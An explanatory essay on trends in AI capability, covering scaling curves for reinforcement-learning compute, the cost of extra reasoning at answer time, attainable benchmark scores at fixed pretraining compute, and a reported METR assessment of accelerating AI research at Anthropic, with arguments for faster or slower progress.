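In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems, a checker scores its answers, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance depends on this kind of compute. They fitted

R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

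R is the pass rate on problems kept out of training, and R0 is its starting value. A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B = 1, a model makes 9% of its possible gain by a tenth of Cmid, and 91% by ten times Cmid.

Rearranging the formula shows that the gap to the ceiling, A − R, follows a BNSL with one break and c0 = 0. The gap is flat at first and later shrinks as a power law with exponent B, so RL on a fixed model produces a break even if nothing unusual happens.

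The researchers combined the best training choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the rest, up to 100,000. The results closely matched the forecast. They did the same for a larger model, fitting up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolating to 45,000. All the fits excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which did not follow the trend.

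The ceiling depended on the training recipe. Calculating the model's final output scores at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while changes such as the order of the training problems mostly affected how quickly the model approached it. Some methods that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the larger model matched and then passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, and longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling. A plateau in one run therefore doesn't show that RL as a whole has reached a limit.

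These forecasts extrapolated by only a factor of two or three, too little to test the shape of the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only with far more compute than most researchers can afford. It also compares the sigmoid with a simpler law in which each doubling of compute improves performance by the same amount. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. In maths, forecasts were very reliable up to twice the compute used for fitting, but they were less reliable in coding and planning.

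The next table shows why a twofold test can't distinguish the two laws. It starts at the sigmoid's midpoint and compares the sigmoid with a straight line that has the same slope there, assuming a possible gain of 40 percentage points and B = 1.

| Increase in RL compute | Gain by the sigmoid | Gain by the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 10 times | 16 points | 23 points |
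| 100 times | 20 points | 46 points |

RL compute has also grown much faster than is sustainable. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Starting from 3.75%, a tenfold increase would raise total training compute by about a third, and another tenfold increase would multiply the new total by about 3.5. Once RL makes up much of the training compute, it can grow only about as fast as the overall compute budget.

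### Compute spent on answering

Developers can also let a finished model use more compute on each question, by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of success, ten attempts give a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63%, and 1,000 make it almost certain. Plotted against the number of attempts, k, on a logarithmic axis, this chance follows another S-shaped curve. Extra attempts help only if someone can pick out the correct answer, which is easy for a program with tests and hard for a business plan.

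Unlike training compute, this compute costs money again with every question, and on some tasks longer reasoning lowers accuracy.

Record scores over time are harder to interpret because models differ in how much reasoning they may do per question. Epoch's index includes entries such as "GPT-5.2 (xhigh)" and "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking)", where the labels in parentheses refer to this allowance. If developers allow more reasoning each year, part of the rise in record scores comes from spending more on each answer. A fairer comparison would fix the cost per question or plot each model's score against it.

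### What a fixed pretraining budget attains

One way to separate pretraining from later improvements is to hold pretraining compute constant and see whether scores still rise. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with about 5,000 existing model evaluations and 2,400 newly tested open models. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated what they call the capability boundary, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed after post-training (the training that follows pretraining). A sigmoid in log compute fit this boundary well. The table gives the boundary at 10^24 FLOP of pretraining compute, about a twentieth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.

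| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable accuracy | Stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Mostly |
| BBH | Hard BIG-Bench tasks | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition maths | 54% | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

To test stability, the researchers fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the line was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The share could not have been more than two points too high, so this result only rules out a larger shortfall. The periods were also close together, with the last three covering only July 2024 to March 2025. The newly tested models extend the check to March 2026, and the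 old boundaries still held for them, with maths as the main exception.

The maths boundary rose mainly for models with a lot of pretraining compute. Contamination, where test questions leak into the training text, could have inflated their scores. Zhang and colleagues checked for it on a related test, the AIME 2025 maths competition, by comparing how models released after the competition did on its problems with what their other maths scores predicted. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), though modest contamination remains possible.

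Change over time looks different when models are compared by parameter count instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3% to 94% on maths and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data. The MMLU-Pro rise is consistent with a stable boundary in compute if developers trained later models of that size on much more text, which uses more pretraining compute.

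The results suggest that post-training improved maths performance at a given pretraining budget, but did much less for tests that depend on knowledge. This fits Epoch AI's warning that the acceleration it found was concentrated in maths and programming, where a computer can check answers and RL works best. The pace of progress may have changed much less for work that is hard to check.

### Anthropic's pace in 2026

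The newest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing staff. On the company's own version of Epoch's index, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

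METR attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but said other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It gave little weight to employees' estimates that the newest model made them 12 times as productive.

The size of the acceleration depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone would also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old pace. A lasting acceleration looks more likely when the unreleased models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress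 from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check.

Outsiders can't verify much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removal makes METR's work harder to check, but said the removed details could help other developers speed up.

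### Faster or slower from here

People who expect further acceleration argue that AI is now improving the methods used to build AI. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this view, which changed several times during the study. thezvi says a naive extrapolation puts AI systems that improve themselves without human help less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

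Whether such a feedback loop speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that the first step of progress takes 12 months, and that each step makes researchers 1.5 times as fast. If each step needs 1.25 times as much research as the last, the next two steps take 10 months and about 8 months. If each step needs twice as much research as the last, they take 16 months and about 21 months. AI speeds up research equally in both cases, so evidence that researchers are getting faster is not enough to forecast an acceleration.

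People who expect progress to slow argue that its inputs can't keep growing at their recent rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. Even with this slowdown, its author gives a median of three years until artificial general intelligence. A shortage of new training text could also slow pretraining.

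The argument that progress will slow has a clear mechanism, and the arithmetic of RL budgets supports it, but it does not rule out new methods, which AI-assisted research might supply. By November 2026, the predicted slowdown had not appeared in Epoch's index or in METR's data from Anthropic, though the forecast period runs to the end of 2027. The argument for acceleration has direct evidence from one company over about a year, most of it unpublished. This evidence makes a return to the pace of 2023 look unlikely in the near term, but it is weak support for expecting a doubled pace to continue for several more years.
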